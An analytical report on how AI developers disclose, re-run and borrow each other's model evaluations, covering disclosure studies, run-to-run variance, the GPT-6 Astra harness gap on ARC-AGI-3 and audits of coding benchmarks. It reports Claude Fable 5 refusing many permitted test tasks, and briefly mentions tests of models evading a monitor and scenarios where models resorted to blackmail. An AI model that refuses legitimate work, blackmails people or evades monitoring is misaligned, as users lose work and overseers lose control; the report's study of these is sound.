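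In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule analysed 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (making models behave as intended) from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project. On a three-point scale, 38.1% of the claims were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated and the rest fell in between. Support was weaker for safety claims, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

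The larger sample reduces the effect of chance, and Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the share of well-supported claims. But that interval covers only sampling error. Anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, including students and small companies, and HELM tests other organisations' models, so the result can't show how well OpenAI or Anthropic supports its safety claims.

Both papers have a single author and come from the programme of ICML, a machine-learning conference. Deciding whether a claim is ambiguous or well supported takes judgement, so it would be useful for a second team to score the same claims.

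### Settings, access and the people behind the tests

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, used software to measure disclosure on a much larger scale. They combined leaderboards, test records and descriptions of benchmarks into a database of 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (101,955 in the paper's main text). They looked for a minimal set of settings needed to repeat each test. For ordinary benchmarks, these were the temperature and maximum output length. For tests of agents, they also looked for the harness, test plan and run limits.

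Of 50,461 entries, each for one model on one measure of one benchmark, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings. Temperature was missing from 93.9% and maximum output length from 95.6%. No entry for an agent test included the test plan or the limits. Even a complete entry might not allow an exact repeat, because the minimal set leaves out hardware and random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices).

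Developers disclosed less than outside testers. The database held results from both for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. In these cases, the outside testers' entries contained on average 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' entries contained none.

But this gap may exaggerate the difference between the original reports. The database takes its results from leaderboards, converted test files and volunteer contributions. If a developer stated the temperature in a system card and someone copied only the score, the temperature would count as missing. The figure of zero is good evidence of what a competitor finds in collected public data, but weaker evidence of what it would find in the system card.

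Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark in the database, so a competitor can rarely compare one published score with another. In 94 of 181 groups of results where several organisations had reported the same measure, the results differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold does not depend on the size of the test. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, two runs of a 200-question test will differ by more than five percentage points about a quarter of the time.

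Less is known about who ran the tests and what access they had. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. They gave each report 0, 1 or 2 points for how thoroughly it covered each of nine items. The average score was 0.86.

On average, the reports scored highest on limitations (1.30), what the evaluators had tested (1.25) and how they had tested it (1.15). They scored much lower on access and resources (0.35), which include whether the evaluators could test without safeguards and how much time and computing power they had. Thirteen reports gave no information about access and resources, and none covered them thoroughly. The average for integrity, which covers how the evaluators were selected and paid, was 0.15, and 17 reports gave no information about it.

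Outside evaluators' reports averaged about 1.0 and developers' own reports about 0.8, so a competitor couldn't assume that an outside report would explain the circumstances of an evaluation much better. Reports from the same company also differed widely. Four Google DeepMind documents had scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

The low score for integrity is partly due to the survey's questions. A developer that tests its own model has no outside evaluator to select, although its staff still have a financial interest in the result. Like STREAM, the survey covered only the quality of reporting, so a report could get full marks for explaining why nobody had reviewed the work.

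Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked at seven other subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content. They scored 186 reports developers published at release and 183 later sources, most of them by third parties. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

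Some of these gaps are worse than others for a competitor. A competitor with access to a rival's model can test it for bias, but depends on the developer to disclose how much the model cost to train, who moderated the training data and under what conditions. The study's sample covers companies, universities, governments and non-profit organisations, and many of its models are far from the frontier. The study also excludes joint reports with evaluators such as UK AISI and METR from its counts, mainly because they cover other subjects, such as biosecurity. It therefore can't show whether developers' reporting on dangerous capabilities has declined too.

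### Why the percentages can't be compared

The studies counted different things and defined success differently, so it would be a mistake to rank their results or conclude, for example, that 38.1% of claims are sound but only 21% are checkable.

| Study | What it counted | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Reed and his co-authors | Criteria met for each test | At least the minimum information, or full detail |
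| Chaudhury | Individual claims | A reader could check the claim from the released information |
| Mahule | Individual claims | The claim was well supported |
| Reuel and colleagues, *Evaluation Cards* | One model's result on one measure | Every setting in a minimal set was present |
| Staufer and colleagues | Nine items in each report | No pass mark, only a score from 0 to 2 |
| Reuel and colleagues, *Who Evaluates AI’s Social Impacts?* | Seven subjects in each report | No pass mark, only a score for each subject |

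The disclosure rate can depend more on the scoring rule than on the reports themselves. The STREAM comparison alone could support saying that companies met 70% of the criteria (16 of 23, at least partly), 35% (8 of 23, fully) or 26% (5 of 19, for Google DeepMind's best-documented test). A rule that requires a result to state every setting is especially strict. If a developer states each of five settings 90% of the time, independently of the others, 41% of its results will lack at least one.

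A developer could support a claim well with a careful account of a private test and still leave outsiders unable to check it. Safety results can likewise look better or worse depending on whether a study examines the evidence for a claim or who reported a score. Mahule found that safety claims were the least well supported, while Reuel and colleagues found that only 0.8% of safety benchmark results came solely from developers, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks.

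The studies agree much more about what reports leave out. Developers usually publish scores and a general description of the test, but often omit the exact settings, what access testers had, or the information needed to repeat the work. A competitor can therefore often learn what a rival tested, but not enough to copy the test.

This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests, because the teams overlap. Anka Reuel co-wrote three of the studies, and Michael Riegler, who led Simula's analysis, co-wrote two of those three. Researchers who share ideas about good reporting tend to look for the same omissions. Still, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti used a different checklist and also found that no company fully described its elicitation.

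### Whether longer reports disclose more method

A longer report can cover more subjects without describing any one test in more detail. The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card has 319 pages, yet Simula found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of its strongest results. Long cards are also harder to read in full. The blogger thezvi regularly reviews such cards but skipped parts of this one in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, partly because much of it resembled the cards for earlier models.

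A longer card also has more room for mistakes. Anthropic had to correct figures in three sections of the same card that used the name Mythos instead of Fable. The two have different safeguards, so the wrong name could mislead a competitor about what Anthropic had tested.

There is some evidence that longer documents disclose more. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) had the impression that model reports had become more detailed over time. Staufer and colleagues scored both a technical paper and a model card for only two model families, Meta's Llama 3 and Google DeepMind's Gemma 2. Technical papers are usually much longer than model cards, and the paper scored higher for both families, with 1.11 against 0.78 for Llama 3 and 0.67 against 0.56 for Gemma 2.

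The Llama 3 paper scored higher on limitations, method and the identity of the evaluators, while the Gemma 2 paper scored higher only on what the evaluators had tested. Two pairs are too few to establish a general rule. But all four documents scored zero on access and integrity, the two largest gaps in the survey, so the longer documents did no better there than the shorter ones.

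## Re-running a published evaluation

To repeat another company's test, a rival needs the questions, the harness, the same model version, the same safeguard settings, a comparable budget, and permission to use the model this way. It can often get some of these, but rarely all. Even with all six, it should expect a somewhat different score, because models don't give the same answers every time.

### What a rival needs

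Many academic benchmarks have public questions, but some builders keep most of theirs private so that models can't train on them. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), from the freelancing company Toptal, tested seven models on 100 programming tasks, each of which asks an agent to change a large existing program. Engineers from Toptal's freelance network wrote the tasks. The team published 24 tasks and kept 76 private, so other developers can't repeat the main result, in which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. They can still check the results for the 24 public tasks, which the team also released. Developers' internal tests, such as Anthropic's 33 questions about bioweapons, are often entirely private.

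Some harnesses are public too, but others belong to the company that ran the test. For example, Simula found that some of Anthropic's strongest results depend on internal test software. A benchmark's name isn't enough to re-run an evaluation either. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards and found that companies reporting the same benchmark may use different versions, tools or settings.

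Small rules in a test procedure can matter as much as the difference between two models. Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated any run that reached the limit on steps or output length, which affected 27 runs by Claude Opus 5.5 and apparently none by GPT-6 Astra. If another developer scored those 27 runs as zero instead, Opus 5.5 would lose roughly three points, most of its lead.

Sometimes a reader can repeat an evaluation's scoring but not the model runs that produced the texts. For *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, anyone can download the models' texts and the scoring software and reproduce the published automatic scores exactly. But nobody can regenerate the texts exactly, because the release lacks a full record of the run settings and software versions.

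The model version is easiest to match when the developer publishes the model's weights (its learned parameters), because anyone can then keep a fixed copy. With a closed model, the developer decides which version customers get and for how long. *ProactBench* (2026), a test of whether models offer useful help that the user didn't ask for, gives each model's identifier and the month of access. The identifier for GPT-5.5 is just "gpt-5.5", and another developer can't be sure that this name will still refer to the same model a year later.

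Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found in *Frontier Lag* that only 18.4% of the academic papers they could read in full stated when the test took place. Among papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was turned on. According to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), independent checks of the most advanced models' scores come weeks to months after release, by which time the developer may have changed the model.

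Safeguard settings are probably the hardest to match, because a rival usually gets the model as an ordinary customer does, with safeguards on.

In the ExpertCrowd-SWE test, a typical attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 took 80 minutes, so its 500 attempts took roughly 670 hours of computer time, although a tester can run many at once. A company that trains frontier models can afford this more easily than a university can, but it still needs to know the limits used in the original test.

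### Permission under the provider's terms

The large developers' terms of use mainly restrict what rivals may build and leave some doubt about what rivals may test. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service", including to train competing models, unless Anthropic expressly approves. The clause doesn't mention benchmarking. A rival that only checks a published score probably complies, but one that uses the results to decide how to improve its own model might not.

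The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* forbids customers to use a model's answers to develop competing AI models, apart from a "Permitted Exception". OpenAI's older *Business Terms* allowed customers to build classifiers that they kept to themselves and to fine-tune OpenAI's own models. Under such terms, a rival can probably publish a score for an OpenAI model but can't train its own model on that model's answers. The rival would need a business account, because OpenAI's consumer terms forbid users to extract answers automatically. Google's terms for its Gemini API also forbid customers to develop competing models with the service.

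In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude and accused it of breaking the terms. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was standard in the industry, according to TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy*. Anthropic agreed that it was, and said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

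Both companies therefore publicly accept that rivals test each other's models. But Anthropic made its promise in a press statement, and its terms let it suspend any customer it reasonably believes has broken the restrictions. It can also end the agreement on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. A rival that wants to check Anthropic's claims depends on Anthropic for access.

### How far two honest runs can differ

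Two teams that run the same test on the same model with identical settings will still get different scores by chance. The size of the difference depends on the number of questions, the number of attempts, and how many questions the model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others.

Let the test have n questions, and let pᵢ be the model's chance of answering question i correctly. One attempt scores 1 or 0, and its variance, a measure of how much the result spreads, is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This is zero when the outcome is certain and highest, at 0.25, when success is a coin flip. If each team makes K independent attempts at every question, the variance of one team's score is mean[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / (nK). The difference between two independent scores has twice that variance:

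variance of the difference = 2 × mean[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / (nK)

If a model has a 50% chance of answering 11 of a test's 33 questions correctly, and its results on the other 22 are certain, the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.25/3, or about 0.083. With one attempt per question, the variance of the difference between two runs' scores is 2 × 0.083/33, or about 0.005, so the standard deviation is about 7 percentage points. About 95% of differences fall within 1.96 standard deviations, or about 14 points. With five attempts per question, they fall within about 6 points.

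This formula applies only when both teams use the same questions. The uncertainty is much wider for the model's performance on other, similar questions. Suppose the 33 questions are a random sample from a large pool, and the model always passes 11 of the 22 certain ones and always fails the other 11. Another sample might well contain more questions that the model always fails, so even with unlimited attempts at these 33, the 95% interval for the model's score on the whole pool would extend about 14 points either side of the measured score.

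This matters when the original questions are private and another developer has to write its own. The table shows how far apart 95% of honest results would fall in this example.

| Questions used by the second team | One attempt per question | Five attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| The same 33 | Within about 14 points | Within about 6 points |
| 33 new ones from the same pool | Within about 24 points | Within about 21 points |

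A 15-point gap would be strong evidence of a real difference if both teams had made five attempts at the same questions, but very weak evidence if the questions were new.

Vrdoljak and colleagues reported 95% intervals of ±0.4 to ±1.9 points for variation between runs, depending on the model, and ±3.3 to ±5.5 points for the choice of tasks. If the 24 public tasks are about as variable as the rest, another developer that re-ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of them could expect its result to differ from the published one by up to 5 or 6 points by chance.

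The smallest of these figures, ±0.4 for Claude Fable 5.1, is probably too low. That model's results on the same task varied more than any other model's, with an average standard deviation of 16.9 points. If the runs were independent, this implies an interval of at least ±1.5. Vrdoljak and colleagues estimated each interval from only five totals, so an interval could easily be too narrow by chance.

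Other tests have also given fairly stable totals. Overall scores on ProactBench varied by less than 1.6 points across three runs each of GPT-5.5 and a smaller model. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle-physics software, includes five full repeats for each of ten locally run models. The standard deviation of a model's total score averaged about 1.3 points.

But individual results can change even when the totals stay stable. In HEPToolBench, 49 of the 280 model-task combinations switched between pass and fail at least once. A rival that re-ran such a test once could match the published total and still get different results from the developer's on several tasks.

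Scores on some tests vary much more between runs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of LiveMCPBench, a test of agents that use software tools, all with the same 95 tasks and configuration. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. With that spread, 95% of pairs of runs would differ by about 15 points or less, so a developer could easily fail to reproduce its own score.

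Part of this variation comes from the grader. In LiveMCPBench, an AI model writes new grading criteria for each task in every run, so it may judge the same work differently from one run to the next. If tasks passed or failed independently, the standard deviation would be at most about 4.7 points, given 95 tasks and an average score of 69.4%. The observed figure is higher, which suggests that something raised or lowered many results together within a run, although 23 runs are too few to rule out chance. A rival that used the formula for independent results would underestimate how much honest runs can differ.

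### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Scores can differ far more between harnesses than between runs. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games whose rules and goals a model has to work out for itself. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number people need. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports best scores of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same private set of games.

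ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. From one step to the next, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit into the model's memory, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
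|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. A rival that tried to repeat the 99.9% result at the right effort level but with the Standard harness would get about 55%, even though nobody had made a false claim. Spending more would not make up the difference. In the Standard harness, the best result cost about $26,000 and the weaker ones between about $37,000 and $50,000, while every Provider Adapter result cost less than $24,000.

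ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with its own developer's features. A competitor could fairly compare its model's Standard score with 62.7%, or build an adapter with its own features and compare that result with 99.9%. Comparing its Standard score with 99.9% would make its model look much worse than it is.

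People made this kind of mistake almost immediately. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% score without naming the harness in its headline summary. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people then widely compared it with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did the same. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

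OpenAI had investigated that low Sol score in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff read some of the model's attempts and saw that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI re-ran the public games with reasoning preserved and compaction switched on, and Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens.

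OpenAI obviously wanted a higher score, but it named the settings it had changed, so others could test its explanation. ARC Prize's later results for Astra fit that explanation well. OpenAI gave no separate score for each setting, so a competitor can't tell from this test how much each one contributed. Another company's model might also gain less from the same changes, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view.

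### Claude Fable 5 and the model that answered for it

Safeguards can also make a re-run misleading, because the tester may not know which model it has tested. Claude Fable 5's filters covered biology, chemistry and AI engineering as well as cybersecurity. In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Through the programming interface (API), a flagged request was refused, and the tester could choose to send it to Opus 4.8.

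According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry but not in the answer. Testers who used it had to search the logs to learn which answers came from Fable 5. A competitor that read only the answers could have mistaken Opus 4.8's work for Fable 5's.

Testers differed in how they scored the tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered instead. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a combined index, counted Opus 4.8's answers, which covered roughly 8% of tasks. Vals AI, another tester, published one set of scores that included Opus 4.8's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the overall Vals index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable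 5 fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and from second place to 94th.

A competitor that re-ran GPQA Diamond could therefore get a result nearly 38 points below Vals AI's higher figure only because it had not switched on the fallback to Opus 4.8. Neither figure measures what Fable 5 itself knows about science, because the higher one includes Opus 4.8's answers and the lower one counts a refusal as a lack of knowledge.

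Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, came closer to separating the results of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Its testers reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. On the tasks it completed alone, Fable 5 passed 22.8%, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the tasks Opus 4.8 took over, the pass rate was 17.6%, and the combined rate was 22.0%. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since a 35% share for Opus 4.8 would give a combined rate of about 21%. Perhaps the testers used a slightly different set of tasks for each figure.

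The comparison on untouched tasks is fair because it uses the same selection of tasks for GPT-5.5. But it covers only the subjects that Anthropic's filters let through, so a competitor still couldn't use it to learn how capable Fable 5 was in biology or cybersecurity, the subjects where a competitor would most want to check a safety claim.

Anthropic also required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms, because they would have exposed its private questions. A developer with its own private tests would have even more reason to decline, since it would be giving those tests to a direct competitor.

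Anthropic later withdrew the model, which made further public tests impossible at the time. Even while a model is available, its developer can adjust the filters, so a re-run a month later might give a different result although the model hasn't changed.

### How large the gaps are in practice

There seems to be little systematic evidence on what happens when someone repeats a developer's published test. Researchers more often repeat their own tests or compare scores that others have published. Developers don't always re-run competing models either. *The novelty exposed* (2026) covers 40 technical reports on models with public weights. In eight of them, the developers re-ran the competing models under a single set-up, as Mistral did for Mistral 7B in 2023. In 22, they took some or all of the competing scores from other reports.

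Re-running competitors' models makes a comparison fairer, but it doesn't guarantee accurate scores. A developer may know how to get the best from its own model but use a poor prompt or harness for the others. To check this, a reader would need to see each competitor's published score next to its re-run score, with an explanation of any gap.

Published scores from different organisations give a rough idea of how often such gaps occur. In Reuel and colleagues' database, scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the groups in which several organisations had reported the same measure. The share was only 7.2% among all combinations of model and benchmark with results from more than one party, but that figure probably includes many combinations whose scores nobody could compare directly because the parties had reported different measures. The higher figure is closer to what a rival would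 find by comparing scores on the same measure.

Even that figure doesn't measure how often a careful re-run would fail, because the organisations had not tried to copy each other's settings. The models and benchmarks that have several testers may not be typical either.

The cases with known causes are more informative. On ProactBench and HEPToolBench, repeats with the same settings usually gave totals within a few points of each other. Changing the harness on ARC-AGI-3 moved scores by 25 points for Sol and 37 for Astra, and changing how refusals were treated moved Fable 5's science score by nearly 38. These extreme cases attracted attention because the gaps were so large. Still, another developer that misses a published score by 20 points should probably look for a difference in the set-up before it suspects bad luck or a false claim. LiveMCPBench shows why it should first check how much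 the particular test varies.

### What a failed re-run proves

Suppose a developer reports 70% on a 33-question test, with five attempts per question, and a rival using the same questions gets 58%. The rival should first work out whether chance could explain the gap. To do this, it needs the results on each question, which show how many questions the model gets right about half the time. If it has only the total, it can assume the worst case, in which the model has the same 70% chance on every question. Then 95% of differences between two runs would fall within about 10 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap of 12. With one attempt per question, the limit would be about 22 points, and chance could explain the gap.

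A gap too large to be chance shows that something differed between the two tests, perhaps the model version, the safeguards, the harness, the grader or the company hosting the model. If the rival followed the published description exactly, the gap also shows that the description left out something important. The original score may still be correct, as both of Astra's scores were.

If a re-run produces a lower score than the published one, that is weak evidence against a claim that the model can do something. Low scores are easy to get by accident, for example with a harness that discards the model's reasoning. A rival developer also has less reason to search for such mistakes, because it benefits when a competitor's model looks weak.

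A higher score is stronger evidence. If a developer reports that its model can't carry out a dangerous task, and a rival gets the same model to do it without cheating, the rival has shown that the model has the ability. The developer may have tested honestly but not tried hard enough. Its conclusion about safety was still wrong, at least for the version the rival tested.

When the scores match, the rival can be more confident that the developer described the test and reported the result accurately. But both runs may share the same faults. For example, OpenAI has found many faulty tasks in coding benchmarks that the whole industry used.

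To find the cause of a mismatch, the rival can change one setting at a time and see which change removes it. This works only for settings the rival controls. It can't switch off another company's filters or bring back a withdrawn model. To show that the published score was wrong, the rival would usually need the developer's transcripts and grading decisions.

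## What developers do with one another's published evaluations

Most public evidence of how developers use their rivals' evaluations comes from the comparison tables in launch announcements and model reports. A few audits and one joint exercise provide more detail. Much other use probably stays private. For example, outsiders learned about OpenAI's internal comparisons with Claude from press coverage of the 2025 dispute over access. Public documents can't show how many test teams read rivals' reports closely, or how often a team repeats a rival's test without publishing the result. A survey of test teams would be much better evidence of both.

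### Copied scores

The main results table in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card suggests that Anthropic relied heavily on competitors' own reports and public leaderboards. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, the table lists 95.5% for Mythos 5 and 80.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but no score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on this test four months earlier. Anthropic could have tested GPT-5.5 itself, but if it did, it left the result out.

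Anthropic ran GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Harbor, which maintains the leaderboard, had measured 81% with a public harness called mini-SWE-agent. Anthropic used the same harness and effort level on its own computers and got 83%, a difference that chance could easily explain. But its main table lists 83.4%, which GPT-5.5 had scored with OpenAI's own Codex harness. Anthropic had no mini-SWE-agent result for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it used that model's best score from the leaderboard, 70.7% with Google's harness. The row therefore compares three companies' models on three harnesses. Anthropic labels the harnesses and gives both competitors their best available scores, but readers can't tell how much of Gemini's deficit comes from the harness.

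OpenAI's September 2026 launch table for GPT-6 Astra has columns for three Claude models and Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI explains in footnotes where some of the Claude scores came from.

| Test | Claude score in the table | Origin of the score |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional (medical questions) | Fable 5.1: 58.1% | OpenAI's own run, with Claude Opus 5 answering what Fable 5.1 refused |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | Opus 5: 70.2% | A run by the test's authors, with official settings |
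| BenchCAD (technical design) | Fable 5.1: 84.3% | A version of the test that Anthropic had changed in three ways |
| ExploitGym (attacking software) | Fable 5.1: 30.4% | The Mythos version, which has fewer safeguards |
| Three life-science tests | None for Fable 5 or 5.1 | OpenAI left them out because they refused most questions |

Someone at OpenAI must have read parts of Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 closely to write these notes, because that card describes the changes to BenchCAD and OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI kept Anthropic's results on the modified BenchCAD but rejected those on the modified OSWorld 2.0. It doesn't state whether Astra's 95.9% on BenchCAD came from the original or the modified test, so Astra's 11-point lead over Fable 5.1 is hard to interpret.

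The choice mattered more on OSWorld 2.0. CometAPI's *Technical Specifications of Claude Fable 5.1* reproduces Anthropic's table, which lists Opus 5 at 75.4% and Fable 5.1 at 77.9%. Astra scored 72.6%, so it would trail both models on Anthropic's figures, but it leads Opus 5 on the official ones. OpenAI had good reason to use official settings for every model. Its table also covers only the tasks that work offline, which may explain some of the gap. But OpenAI left the Fable 5.1 cell empty and called Astra the world's best model for using a computer. A reader who hadn't seen Anthropic's table wouldn't know that the strongest competing result was missing.

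Other figures differ without explanation. According to TechSpot, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 scored 42% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 24.7% on Terminal-Bench Science. OpenAI's table lists 44.5% and 21.4%. Both companies list OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 22.4% on the science test, so Fable 5 ranks above it in Anthropic's figures and below it in OpenAI's. OpenAI may have revised its table after the launch, because a copy of its coding results by Vellum, an AI software company, lists Fable 5 at 42.0%, as Anthropic did.

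Matching figures aren't necessarily better evidence than conflicting ones. Both companies report that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but one may have copied the other, or both may have copied a leaderboard. If so, there was only one measurement, and any mistake in it appears in both companies' documents.

A developer also chooses which rivals to include in its comparisons. OpenAI's table has no column for Meta, although Meta had reported 75.4% for its Muse Spark 1.3 on the coding test DeepSWE earlier the same week, according to Vellum. Astra scored 74.1%. DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, so Meta's lead is one or two tasks. That is very little evidence, but it weakens OpenAI's claim that Astra is the best model for software engineering. OpenAI did include an unfavourable comparison with Fable 5.1, which scored 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions,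 compared with 57.2% for Astra.

### Borrowed tests

Developers regularly use tests built by competitors. Anthropic's June card includes results on SWE-bench Verified, BrowseComp (finding obscure facts on the web) and HealthBench, all of which OpenAI had published. Mythos 5 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on BrowseComp and HealthBench. Borrowing a test is convenient because the competitor has usually published its own scores.

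A developer that uses another company's benchmark may not run it the same way. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored 66.0% on OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, above the 63.4% OpenAI reported for Astra. When OpenAI tested Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, it reported 60.9%. OpenAI adjusted the scores for answer length and used GPT-5.4 as the grader, and Fable 5's safeguards may have changed some answers. Any of these could explain the gap between 66.0% and 60.9%. Which company appears to lead therefore depends on which of those two scores a competitor sees.

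A developer that copies a competitor's version of a test also depends on the competitor's description of it. In a correction dated June 25, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its June card described a change to BenchCAD's grading that it had not yet made when it produced the published scores. For about two weeks, anyone who followed the description exactly would have graded answers differently from Anthropic.

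Sometimes a competitor runs the test itself. Cursor, which sells a coding tool and trains its own coding model, Composer, built CursorBench from real coding tasks. Anthropic published Cursor's scores for Fable 5 (72.9%) and GPT-5.5 (64.3%) and noted that Cursor had measured them independently. These scores are better evidence than a developer's test of its own model, although Cursor chose the tasks and the harness.

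Anthropic has also released tests for others to use. They include SHADE-Arena, which measures whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, and the scenarios from its study of agentic misalignment, in which models sometimes resorted to blackmail. Neither appears in OpenAI's launch table for Astra, but that is only weak evidence that OpenAI doesn't use them, since a launch table covers a small part of the evaluations a company runs.

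### Audits of shared coding tests

OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks are the most thorough checks any developer has published of evaluations that its rivals also report. Each task in these benchmarks is based on a real change to a public software project, and the model has to make the same change. A task counts as solved only if the model's code passes tests that the model can't see.

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from an older benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examines 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they found.

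The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required a particular way of writing the code, such as using a function name that the instructions didn't mention. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the instructions. The remaining 5.1% had other faults. The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. The known faulty tasks make up about 16% of all 500, but OpenAI didn't audit the other 362.

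OpenAI also tested whether models had seen the answers in training. It gave GPT-5 the official solution to each task and up to 15 turns to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash to reveal details of it. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some tasks. GPT-5 could have given the answers away in its questions, so OpenAI used a second AI judge to check the strongest cases and reviewed the published examples by hand. It didn't report a contamination rate for each model, so a competitor can't tell from this test which model's scores benefited most.

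OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same, but Anthropic included it in its June card. Mythos 5 averaged 95.5%, or about 22 failures among the 500 tasks. OpenAI's audit had found 82 of the 500 tasks faulty and described them as extremely difficult or impossible. Even if all the failures were among those 82, Mythos 5 must have passed about 60 of them. It may have memorised some solutions or guessed what the hidden tests required. Anthropic refers readers to its screening for memorised answers in an earlier card, but if OpenAI's audit was right, the score is too high to measure only coding skill.

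OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. By early July 2026 it had audited that benchmark too, and it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming faults in 200 (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30% of the benchmark.

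The true share could be higher, because nobody closely reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The engineers' judgements were also not fully independent of the software, because they could look at its analysis after forming their own view. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI agents.

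OpenAI had a stake in the result, since GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro in Anthropic's June table, more than 20 points behind Mythos 5. But the audit also forced OpenAI to withdraw its own advice, and OpenAI had already criticised a benchmark it had built itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that another tester, Artificial Analysis, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

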